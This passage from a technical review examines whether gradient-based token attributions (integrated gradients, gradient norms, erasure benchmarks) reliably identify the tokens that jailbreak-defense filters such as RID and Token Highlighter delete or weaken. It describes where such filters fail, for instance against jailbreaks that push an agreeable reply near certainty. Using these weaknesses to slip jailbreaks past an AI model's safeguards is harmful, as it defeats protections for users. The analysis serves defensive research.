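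Recomputing gradients after each deletion helps much less when a filter deletes the tokens with large gradients. If a and b are two phrasings of the same jailbreak instruction, the filter deletes c first because it is the only token with a nonzero gradient. The gradients of a and b are still zero after that, so the filter still can't identify either one.

Removing one token at a time and measuring the effect has the same weakness, because it correctly shows that neither token matters alone. The score of Shilpika and colleagues has this weakness too, because it also handles one token at a time.

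Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of this redundancy in the attention mechanism of language models. The model computes an attention score for each position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which carries the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are suppressed, which moves the weight to the third position. They compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers fire and either shot would kill, so stopping one soldier at a time makes each appear to have no effect.

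The gradient of an output z with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which z changes with that weight. If the positions with substantial weights all have the same g, their terms cancel, and the other terms are small because their weights are small. Edin and colleagues found this effect in all the models and inputs they tested, and call it attention self-repair.

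Self-repair doesn't make a token's whole gradient vanish, because the token also affects the output through its value. In the example, the output still changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in either of the first two values. So in a real model, self-repair is more likely to shrink a redundant token's score than to reduce it to zero.

Gradient times input can also overestimate the effect of removing an input in a transformer. Attention multiplies two quantities that may both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two quantities are 4 and 5 times the input, their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input predicts a change of 360 because it counts the input's effect once through each factor. Edin and colleagues correct for both overestimates and underestimates by changing how gradients pass backward through the network.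 On several language models and tasks, their method identified influential tokens more faithfully than earlier gradient methods. But they chose the attention correction by experiment, so it is not guaranteed to match the effect of deleting a particular set of tokens.

### Confident replies

Gradients also shrink when the model is nearly certain of its reply. In a choice between two replies, let z be the model's raw score (its logit) for the target reply, so that the reply's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With the loss L = −log p, the chain rule gives

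∇ᵢL = −(1 − p) ∇ᵢz

for token i. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.001 when p = 0.999, so the same effect on the logit produces a gradient 500 times smaller.

The first-order estimate can be far too low when the output probability p is close to 1. At p = 0.999, the logit is about 6.9. If deleting a token lowers the logit by 10, p falls to about 0.04 and the loss, −log p, rises by more than 3. If the logit responds linearly, the first-order estimate of that rise is 0.01, about 300 times too small.

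Every token in the prompt shares the factor 1 − p, though, so it doesn't change their ranking. If two tokens have logit gradients of length 3 and 1, their gradient norms are 1.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.003 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A filter that removes every token with a norm above 0.1 would remove both in the first case and neither in the second. If the target is an agreeable reply, such a filter would be least effective against the most successful jailbreaks, because they bring p closest to 1. Token Highlighter avoids this by always selecting the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, and RID avoids it by deleting a fixed share.

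The same factor applies when the model chooses one token from its whole vocabulary. It causes the near-cancellation that Gradient Token Masking avoids by using a hidden-state score. In this case, the ranking also depends on how the model distributes probability among the alternatives.

With a target of several tokens, the order can change. The loss is a sum over the reply's tokens, and each has its own probability p_t:

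∇ᵢL = −Σ_t (1 − p_t) ∇ᵢm_t,

where m_t is the log-odds of reply token t, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Consider a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5. One prompt token has a gradient of 10 on the first token's log-odds and no effect on the second's. Another has a gradient of 1 on the second and no effect on the first. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.5 in size, so the token with the larger effect on the log-odds ranks far lower.

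This affects Token Highlighter because its target is a whole sentence. If a jailbreak makes "Sure" almost certain but leaves the later words uncertain, the ranking will mostly reflect what influences those later words. The tokens that made "Sure" likely can then rank low, even though they might be the ones worth removing.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients address saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the actual input x and a neutral baseline x′. The attribution for input i is

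IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and programs approximate it with a finite number of steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that the approximation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the removal effect.

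In the redundancy example, a and b both equal α along the path, so each gradient is 1 − α, with an average of 0.5. Each token therefore gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the effect of removing both tokens. This follows from a general property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but a token's attribution need not equal the effect of removing it. Here each token gets 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect. The scores would at least indicate that a filter that deletes low-scoring tokens should not delete both.

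A worse case is the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. The first input is smaller along the whole path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it the full attribution of 1 and gives the second input 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this example to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, a method from game theory that would give each input 0.5, and calls the choice between them somewhat subjective. The choice is less subjective for a filter, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so an input with zero attribution has the largest possible removal effect. An attack that needs two ingredients at once could behave like this.

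Integrated gradients are sometimes presented as the only method that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms, including completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs of this uniqueness fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't show that the straight path is the right one for text.

### Baselines, paths and wasted steps

The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the saturation example were 1.5 instead of 0, the whole path would lie in the flat region and the attribution would be 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same point with a path on which a ReLU is never active.

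A black picture is a common baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Researchers have used the zero vector, the embedding of a padding token, and the embedding of a mask token, which some models learn to treat as a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask works well in diffusion language models, because they generate text by filling in masked positions and are trained on masked text throughout. Most chat models predict one token after another and never learn to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information.

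The path used by integrated gradients is also a problem. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, note that a straight line between two embeddings passes through points far from any word, where the model has had no training. Their method bends the path towards real words, though the points still aren't exactly words because each coordinate has to move steadily from the baseline to its final value. They tested it on three sentiment classifiers, each on three datasets, and it did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. In one combination, removing the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.11 with gradient times input, 0.25 with integrated gradients and 0.31 with the bent path. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) is a later variant that spaces the points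 more evenly.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) criticizes moving all the words at once, and instead moves one word while holding the others fixed. This keeps the rest of the sentence intact but brings back the redundancy problem. If only a changes while b stays at 1, the gradient for a is 0 along the whole path, so its attribution is also 0. In general, the total attribution for a word on such a path equals the effect of replacing that word alone with the baseline, which one extra run of the model could measure directly.

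Many of the steps can also fall where the output hardly changes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) studied this in three image classifiers. In one, Inception-v3, 90% of the output's total change had occurred by α = 0.28 on average. With 20 evenly spaced steps, about 14 would come after that point.

Those later steps, in the saturated region, contributed about 2.5 times as much to the attribution as the rest of the path, measured by norm, even though the gradients there should be close to zero. Completeness allows this because it constrains only the sum, so large positive and negative attributions for different pixels can cancel. The saturated part was also noisier. When Miglani and colleagues left it out, the rankings predicted the effect of removing pixels better, scoring 0.284 compared with 0.249 for the full path.

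### Results in large language models

In recent language models, the part of the integration path near the baseline can be the bigger problem. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined a case where Llama 3.2 predicted "liberal" after a text that mentioned Columbia. The ordinary gradient norm pointed to "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave far too much weight to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the model receives almost no information and attends mainly to the earliest tokens, whatever they are, a tendency called an attention sink. The gradients there were also large, so they dominated the average. Further along the path, words like "and" often scored highest.

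Liu and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with gradient times input in an erasure test on six models. They set the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. In one dataset, LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The other consists of translations from German to English. The table shows the fall averaged over the three levels, and a larger fall is better.

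| Model | LAMBADA, gradient times input | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | Translation, gradient times input | Translation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

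Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five and better in one, and took roughly 20 times as much computation. The test used the same zero vector as the baseline, which should have favored integrated gradients if anything. All the models are small, but they were tested in a setting closer to that of a text filter than Sanyal and Ren's classifiers were.

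The evidence is mixed. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer the outputs of language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. The best method probably depends on the model and the task, as Gemma 3 4B's opposite results on the two datasets also suggest.

Even completeness can fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested it on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. As the embeddings move along the path, the choice of subnetworks changes abruptly, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't reflect. The median gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced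 the gap to 17% with 200 steps.

The rankings were still useful. In a deletion test, they beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens that Nguyen examined, and the size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did. Completeness therefore isn't a good basis for trusting or rejecting a ranking.

Integrated gradients can also rank prompt tokens differently depending on whether they are computed for a target token's probability p or for log p. Ordinary gradients avoid this problem, even when the model is confident, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, and all prompt tokens share the factor p at the actual input. Along a path, p changes from point to point, so it is no longer a common factor. When Nguyen computed integrated gradients for both quantities, the rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the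 same order.

### What an attribution can't reveal

A better baseline or path might remove some of these difficulties. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that applies to any complete and linear method, whatever its baseline or path. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

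The theorem concerns someone who sees only an input's attribution and wants to know how the model behaves when that input changes by up to some distance δ. It makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

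For any behavior inside the range and any attribution value, there is then a model that has both. The construction keeps the model unchanged inside the range and adjusts it outside until it has the required attribution. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the actual input and have the same attribution. If a test based on the attribution is used to distinguish two behaviors, its worst-case probabilities of identifying each one correctly add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

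Soft removal fits these assumptions well because it moves an embedding towards zero without reaching it. The three models below each take one input, x = 2, with a baseline of 0, and the filter multiplies x by 0.3.

| Model | Gradient at x = 2 | Integrated gradients | Fall in output at 0.3x | Fall in output at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x/0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, x) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
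| x/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The second model is a variant of the saturation example. The integrated gradient is 1 in every row, but shrinking the input lowers the output by between 0 and 0.7, depending on the model. The ordinary gradient differs for the third model but is the same for the first two. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs, which matters here because a token's embedding has thousands of entries.

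The theorem doesn't cover every filter. With a single input, completeness gives the exact effect of moving that input all the way to the baseline, as the last column shows. If one treats deletion as a switch with two positions, the input doesn't vary continuously. (Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.) A filter that deletes tokens outright may therefore fall outside the theorem, but the example of the minimum shows that integrated gradients can still assign zero to a token that the output needs.

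The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attribution methods could work much better on a trained language model than on the models in the proof. To test ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used attribution methods to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Ordinary gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than chance on the images. These results suggest that the problem also occurs in ordinary trained networks, but none of the networks processed language, so the experiments don't settle how the theorem applies to prompts.

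For small enough changes to an input, ordinary gradients are guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to that input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can take a lot of computation. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs to reach 90% reliability.

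Once a filter has selected which tokens to delete or weaken, running the model once more on the altered prompt measures how the loss changes, including the effect of any saturation or redundancy among those tokens. This check would catch, for example, a deletion that makes an agreeable reply more likely. It wouldn't find a better set of tokens, because that would require testing many combinations.

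## Do gradient scores find the tokens a language model relies on?

Small functions can show that gradient scores can fail, but not how often they fail in trained models. RID's deletion stage relies on the claim that, in trained models, the words with the smallest gradients affect a sentence's meaning least. Li and colleagues credit this idea to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the GCG attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. But Zou and colleagues used gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then ran the model on candidates from the shortlist to measure the loss exactly. This supports the claim that gradients can help find changes worth testing, which is much weaker than the claim RID needs.

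RID's claim is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows for certain which words a model relied on. Two teams got around this by making models rely on words the teams had chosen.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) taught classifiers to rely on known tokens. They used two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled by people as toxic or not. They added examples to each dataset that contained special tokens absent from the original text, and labeled these examples using one of three simple rules. Under the first rule, a single token determined the label. Under the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. Under the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

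They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test examples that all contained the special tokens, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The classifiers that learned the rules must therefore have relied on the special tokens.

A good attribution method should rank these tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues compared the gradient norm, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. They tested the methods on BERT, an early Transformer, and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The table gives the share of the top one or two places held by the planted tokens, averaged over the three datasets. For integrated gradients, it uses the baseline that worked best on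 each network.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

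The gradient norm was the best method on BERT and the worst on the LSTM. On BERT it was nearly perfect, while gradient times input found fewer than half of the planted tokens. On the LSTM, gradient times input did better on average with every rule. Ding, Xu and Koehn found a similar reversal between a Transformer and a convolutional network in their word-alignment study. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because each layer adds its output to its input.

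Good results with an easy rule also didn't carry over to a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but with the second rule its share fell to 0.35 on the longer film reviews. Small changes in how the score was calculated mattered too. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length, the share fell from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46.

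For the LSTM's two-token rules, the gradient norm tended to rank one token high and the other low. On the toxicity data, one had to go 26 places down the ranking on average to find both tokens of the second rule. A filter that deletes high-scoring tokens could still succeed, since deleting either token breaks the rule, but one that keeps only high-scoring tokens would lose a token the classifier needed.

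These results seem to favor Token Highlighter, which uses the gradient norm, over RID, which uses gradient times input, since both methods are applied to Transformers. But a planted token is easy to find because it always helps to decide the label and has no other role in the text. It resembles a backdoor trigger more than a role-play prompt. The networks were also classifiers, and each was trained only once.

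### A needle in a haystack

A later test used models that generate text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a short message in a long passage of unrelated text. (This is a different team from the one that designed Gradient Token Masking.) The message gave the password to an invented place, and the prompt ended by asking for the password, so the model could get the answer only from the message. Zhang and colleagues first made sure that the model answered correctly, and then scored every token in the prompt for its contribution to the answer. Their measure is

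hit ratio = (total score of the system prompt, the message and the question) / (total score of all tokens),

where the system prompt is the standing instruction at the start.

A method that gives every token the same score has a hit ratio equal to the share of relevant tokens, which is 7.5% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B, by length of prompt:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
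|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 1.88% |
| Gradient norm | 11.49% | 8.21% | 4.44% | 2.28% |
| Gradient times input | 12.20% | 4.44% | 3.49% | 1.68% |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 18.27% | 12.28% | 6.62% |
| ABO | 41.75% | 31.72% | 25.54% | 18.83% |

AT2 is an existing method that uses a linear model. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), Zhang and colleagues' own method, adjusts the model's attention to each token to find which changes make the answer more likely. They also tested methods based on Shapley values, attention and the model's predicted probabilities. All the existing methods put more than half of the score on irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and several came close to the equal-score baseline beyond 2,000 tokens. Apart from the baseline, the two gradient scores had the lowest hit ratios at every length in the table, and at 4,000 tokens gradient times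 input was below the baseline.

Answers with several tokens were even harder. At 1,000 tokens, the gradient norm's hit ratio fell to 8.39%, less than one percentage point above the baseline. This matters for filters because RID and Token Highlighter both differentiate the probability of a phrase rather than a single token.

Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced score tends to go to frequent function words, such as "the" and "of", and to punctuation and paragraph breaks. They suggest that existing methods fail to separate tokens that are prominent in the model's attention from tokens that cause its output. However, their example heat map comes from AT2, so it is weak evidence about gradients.

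### Total score and ranking

A filter doesn't use the total score, though. It uses the order of the tokens, and the hit ratio is a poor guide to that. Suppose each of the 75 relevant tokens in a 1,000-token prompt has a score of 1.6, and each of the other 925 has a score of 1. The ranking is perfect, because every relevant token comes before every irrelevant one. But the hit ratio is

75 × 1.6 / (75 × 1.6 + 925) = 120 / 1,045 ≈ 11.5%,

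which is what the gradient norm achieved. The real ranking was surely worse than this, but one can't tell from the hit ratio how much worse.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking directly. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from the long prompts of a question-answering benchmark and measured how often the model still chose the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, after they deleted different shares of the prompt.

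| Method | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient times input | 80.2% | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

The gradient rankings look much better here than in the needle test. Deleting the lower-ranked half of the prompt's tokens reduced accuracy hardly any more than deleting the lowest-ranked tenth. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 41.0% using the gradient norm and 3.6% using the baseline. Results were similar for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model also from 2025, at 38.1% and 4.3%. The choice between the two gradient scores didn't matter, although it had mattered a great deal on BERT.

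This is fairly good evidence that low gradients mark text that recent models can do without, at least when a prompt contains plenty of it. RID's recommended settings delete at most 15% of a prompt, well within the range where accuracy held up. But most of the text in this kind of benchmark is irrelevant to the question, and a 69-token jailbreak, like the one in RID's worked example, contains much less expendable text. The baseline may also exaggerate the benefit of the gradient. Because its scores are all equal, the order of deletion depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that starts at one end of the prompt might delete the instructions or the question first.

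The poor results for gradients may also be less reliable because Zhang and colleagues were proposing a replacement, ABO. Its penalty pushes down the scores of tokens it doesn't need, which should raise its hit ratio almost by design. Even so, ABO put more than half of its score on irrelevant text. In the deletion test, where only the order of the scores matters, ABO led the gradient norm by about 2 percentage points with half of the prompt deleted and 24 points with 90% deleted. The comparison between gradients and equal scores is less suspect, since Zhang and colleagues had no reason to make gradients look good.

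The same paper tests something close to a safety filter. Zhang and colleagues took 1,225 prompts that tend to make a model produce toxic text, scored each token for its contribution to a list of toxic words, and replaced the top-scoring tokens with blanks. The average toxicity rating of Mistral-7B's replies fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. They did not test gradient scores here, because they included only the methods that had done best earlier.

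### Deleting the words with the lowest scores

A model can still give the right answer to a prompt that no longer makes sense to a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this with input reduction, which scores each word by gradient times input, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They applied it to questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences for which the model judges whether one follows from the other. In the question tasks, they shortened only the questions and left the paragraphs and pictures intact.

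Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest version of each input that kept the model's prediction the same. Questions about paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words on average. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The model gave the same correct answer to both, and its confidence rose from 0.78 for the full question to 0.91 for the shortened one.

People did much worse on the shortened questions. On the questions about paragraphs, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and on the questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. Feng and colleagues also showed people each shortened question next to one of the same length made by deleting words at random. People preferred the gradient-based version 54% of the time for paragraphs and 62% for pictures, so using gradients to choose which words to delete preserved little more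 of the meaning than deleting words at random.

Removing only the first few low-scoring words often makes a question unclear to a reader. In one example, a paragraph describes where two football teams practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word with the lowest score is "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still picks the right place with about the same confidence.

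Feng and colleagues report that the gradient score selected the same words as removing each word and measuring the effect. The score correctly showed that the model could produce its answer without "Broncos", but that doesn't mean the word adds little to the meaning of the question.

So even perfect estimates of the removal effect wouldn't justify RID's rationale. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the nine-word question, and removing 11% of a question is within RID's recommended limit. RID's second pass answers only the model's restatement of the shortened prompt, so if the restatement lacks the removed word, the final answer can't account for it. An ordinary user might then get a confident answer to a different question. In a harmful request, the removed word could be the one that would have made the model refuse.

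Running the model again on the shortened prompt can reveal saturation, but it wouldn't help here because the model's confidence barely changes. Recomputing the scores after each deletion isn't reliable either. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, which measured the effect of removing each word directly, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

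RID may do less damage than this. The models in the study are much older and weaker than today's, and the problem came partly from how they were trained. When Feng and colleagues trained them further to be uncertain about meaningless fragments, the average length of the shortened questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. A current chat model might also detect that a question is missing its subject. In Li and colleagues' own check on jailbreak prompts, deletion did little harm to the restated questions, but they didn't report the same check for ordinary prompts, where an altered question would harm users most.

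### Agreement with human judgment

Other studies compare the scores with the words that people consider important. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) did this for three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B) that they had trained to classify text. GPT-4.1 provided the reference rankings by listing the words that mattered most to the correct label. As a check, two human annotators ranked the words of 100 sentences from each dataset. For hateful posts, the annotators' agreement was 0.62 with each other and 0.54 with GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reference is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human judgment.

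For hateful posts, the ten words that integrated gradients ranked highest included 60% to 62% of the reference words. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the method concentrates on a small set of explicit slurs and misses words that are hateful only in context. A post can be hateful without containing any slurs, such as one in their data that blames refugees for "sucking up all the oxygen".

If integrated gradients does miss context, that may be because the classifiers miss it too. Masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy on hateful posts by 51% on Llama and 57% on Qwen. Masking the top words from the team's own method, which found slightly more of the reference words, lowered it by 46% and 44%. On these two models, integrated gradients was better at finding the words the classifier used, even though it agreed less with the reference. On Mistral it was worse,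 with a drop of 35% compared with 45% for the team's method. A filter built on such a score could remove the slurs from a hateful message and leave the rest of its content in place.

But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The two methods differed by only 3 or 4 percentage points in the share of reference words they found. Joshi and colleagues also cite better agreement on the order of the words as a sign that integrated gradients focuses on slurs, but its agreement was higher on only one of the three models, and by just 0.01. In their hateful example, integrated gradients ranked "bag" first on Qwen, ahead of several slurs. That looks more like noise than a narrow focus on toxic words.

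*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares attributions with the passages that people marked as hateful in several languages. Agreement varied with the dataset and with the method used to turn scores into a yes-or-no choice for each token. A filter must also make this choice. Token Highlighter always selects a quarter of the tokens, however much of the prompt the attack takes up. Gradient-based scores often marked fragments of words, which helped them find slurs inside longer compounds. LIME, which scores whole words, tended to miss these slurs. Marking fragments is useful in an explanation, but a filter that deletes only the fragment leaves the rest of the word, and a capable model may still guess the word from what remains.

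In harmless questions, Token Highlighter selects tokens such as "How" and "?", which are even further from what a reader would choose, since most people would mark the topic. Hu and colleagues also recommend using the marked tokens to explain to users why the model refused. But the filter marks the same kinds of tokens in harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a user would learn very little about what was wrong with the request.

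## What do erasure benchmarks measure, and does a good score carry over to filtering?

The most direct way to find out whether a model relied on certain words is to remove them. An erasure test removes tokens in order of attribution and measures how the output changes, so it doesn't require knowing beforehand which words should matter. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known benchmark for explanations of this kind. It has seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Those marks are used to judge whether an explanation is plausible. To test whether it is also faithful, *ERASER* uses two measures that need only the model.

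Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original prediction when it reads the input x, and let r be the tokens that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full input, 0.30 without the top-scoring tokens and 0.80 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which is high, so the model needed the selected tokens. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which is low, so those tokens were almost enough by themselves. (The name is confusing, because a better explanation has a lower sufficiency.)

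An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If two phrases in a prompt each guarantee the answer, an explanation that selects only one of them has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because the other phrase still produces the answer when the selected one is removed.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency roughly match the two kinds of text filter. Token Highlighter weakens the highest-scoring tokens, so comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. RID deletes the lowest-scoring tokens and gives the model the rest, as a sufficiency test does. But RID keeps at least 85% of the prompt at its recommended settings, while a sufficiency test may keep only a few words.

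### Deletion and insertion curves

Any single cut-off is arbitrary, so many tests change the prompt in steps and plot the probability of the model's original answer. A deletion curve starts from the full prompt and removes the highest-scoring tokens first. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the highest-scoring tokens first, so a good ranking gives a large area. Some teams instead plot how often the answer changes, in which case a good ranking gives a large area for deletion and a small one for insertion.

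The area summarizes the whole curve, but a filter operates at one point on it. Here are deletion curves for two rankings of the same four tokens:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| Ranking B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.425 |

Both rankings would get the same benchmark score, but a filter that removes a quarter of the prompt would lower the probability to 0.50 with ranking A and only to 0.80 with ranking B.

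### Lost evidence or damage?

The main objection to erasure tests is that a prompt with many of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may just handle broken text badly. If removing the same number of random tokens lowers the probability to 0.40, the ranking accounts for only 0.10 of the fall. This comparison isn't decisive, because some tokens matter more than others to a text's coherence, and losing one can confuse a model that never used it as evidence.

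The first well-known reply was to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which blanks out the pixels that a method rates most important in both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images. Because the new classifier has learned from images with blanked pixels, a fall in its accuracy means that the missing pixels carried information. Neither plain gradients nor integrated gradients found informative pixels any better than random selection did. Only two methods beat random selection, and both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

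ROAR has its own weakness because it tests a different model from the one in question. If two words carry the same information, the retrained model can learn to use whichever one is left, even if the original model relied on the other. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*. They masked a few tokens at a time, retrained, and computed new scores from the retrained model before masking more, so a redundant word could rise in the ranking once the word it duplicated was masked. They tested attention, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets. Each method's faithfulness depended on both the task and the model.

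Other studies included erased text in training so that it would be familiar to the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) trained text classifiers on partly erased inputs, then compared several methods, including integrated gradients, with a random search that tries many selections of tokens and keeps the best one. The only method that consistently beat random search on the six datasets was another search, which the paper introduced. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) also added masking to training and tested nine attribution methods on 16 datasets. The only methods that became consistently more faithful work by masking tokens, which gradient methods don't do.

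This objection matters less for a filter. Damage to the text causes errors when the aim is to explain a prediction, but a filter sends the damaged text to the model, so the damage is part of the filter's real effect. If the model refuses a jailbreak because the text is garbled, the filter has worked. Training the model on masked prompts might even be counterproductive, since a model that handles missing words well might still follow a jailbreak that has lost some.

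### Scores that rise with the amount of text kept

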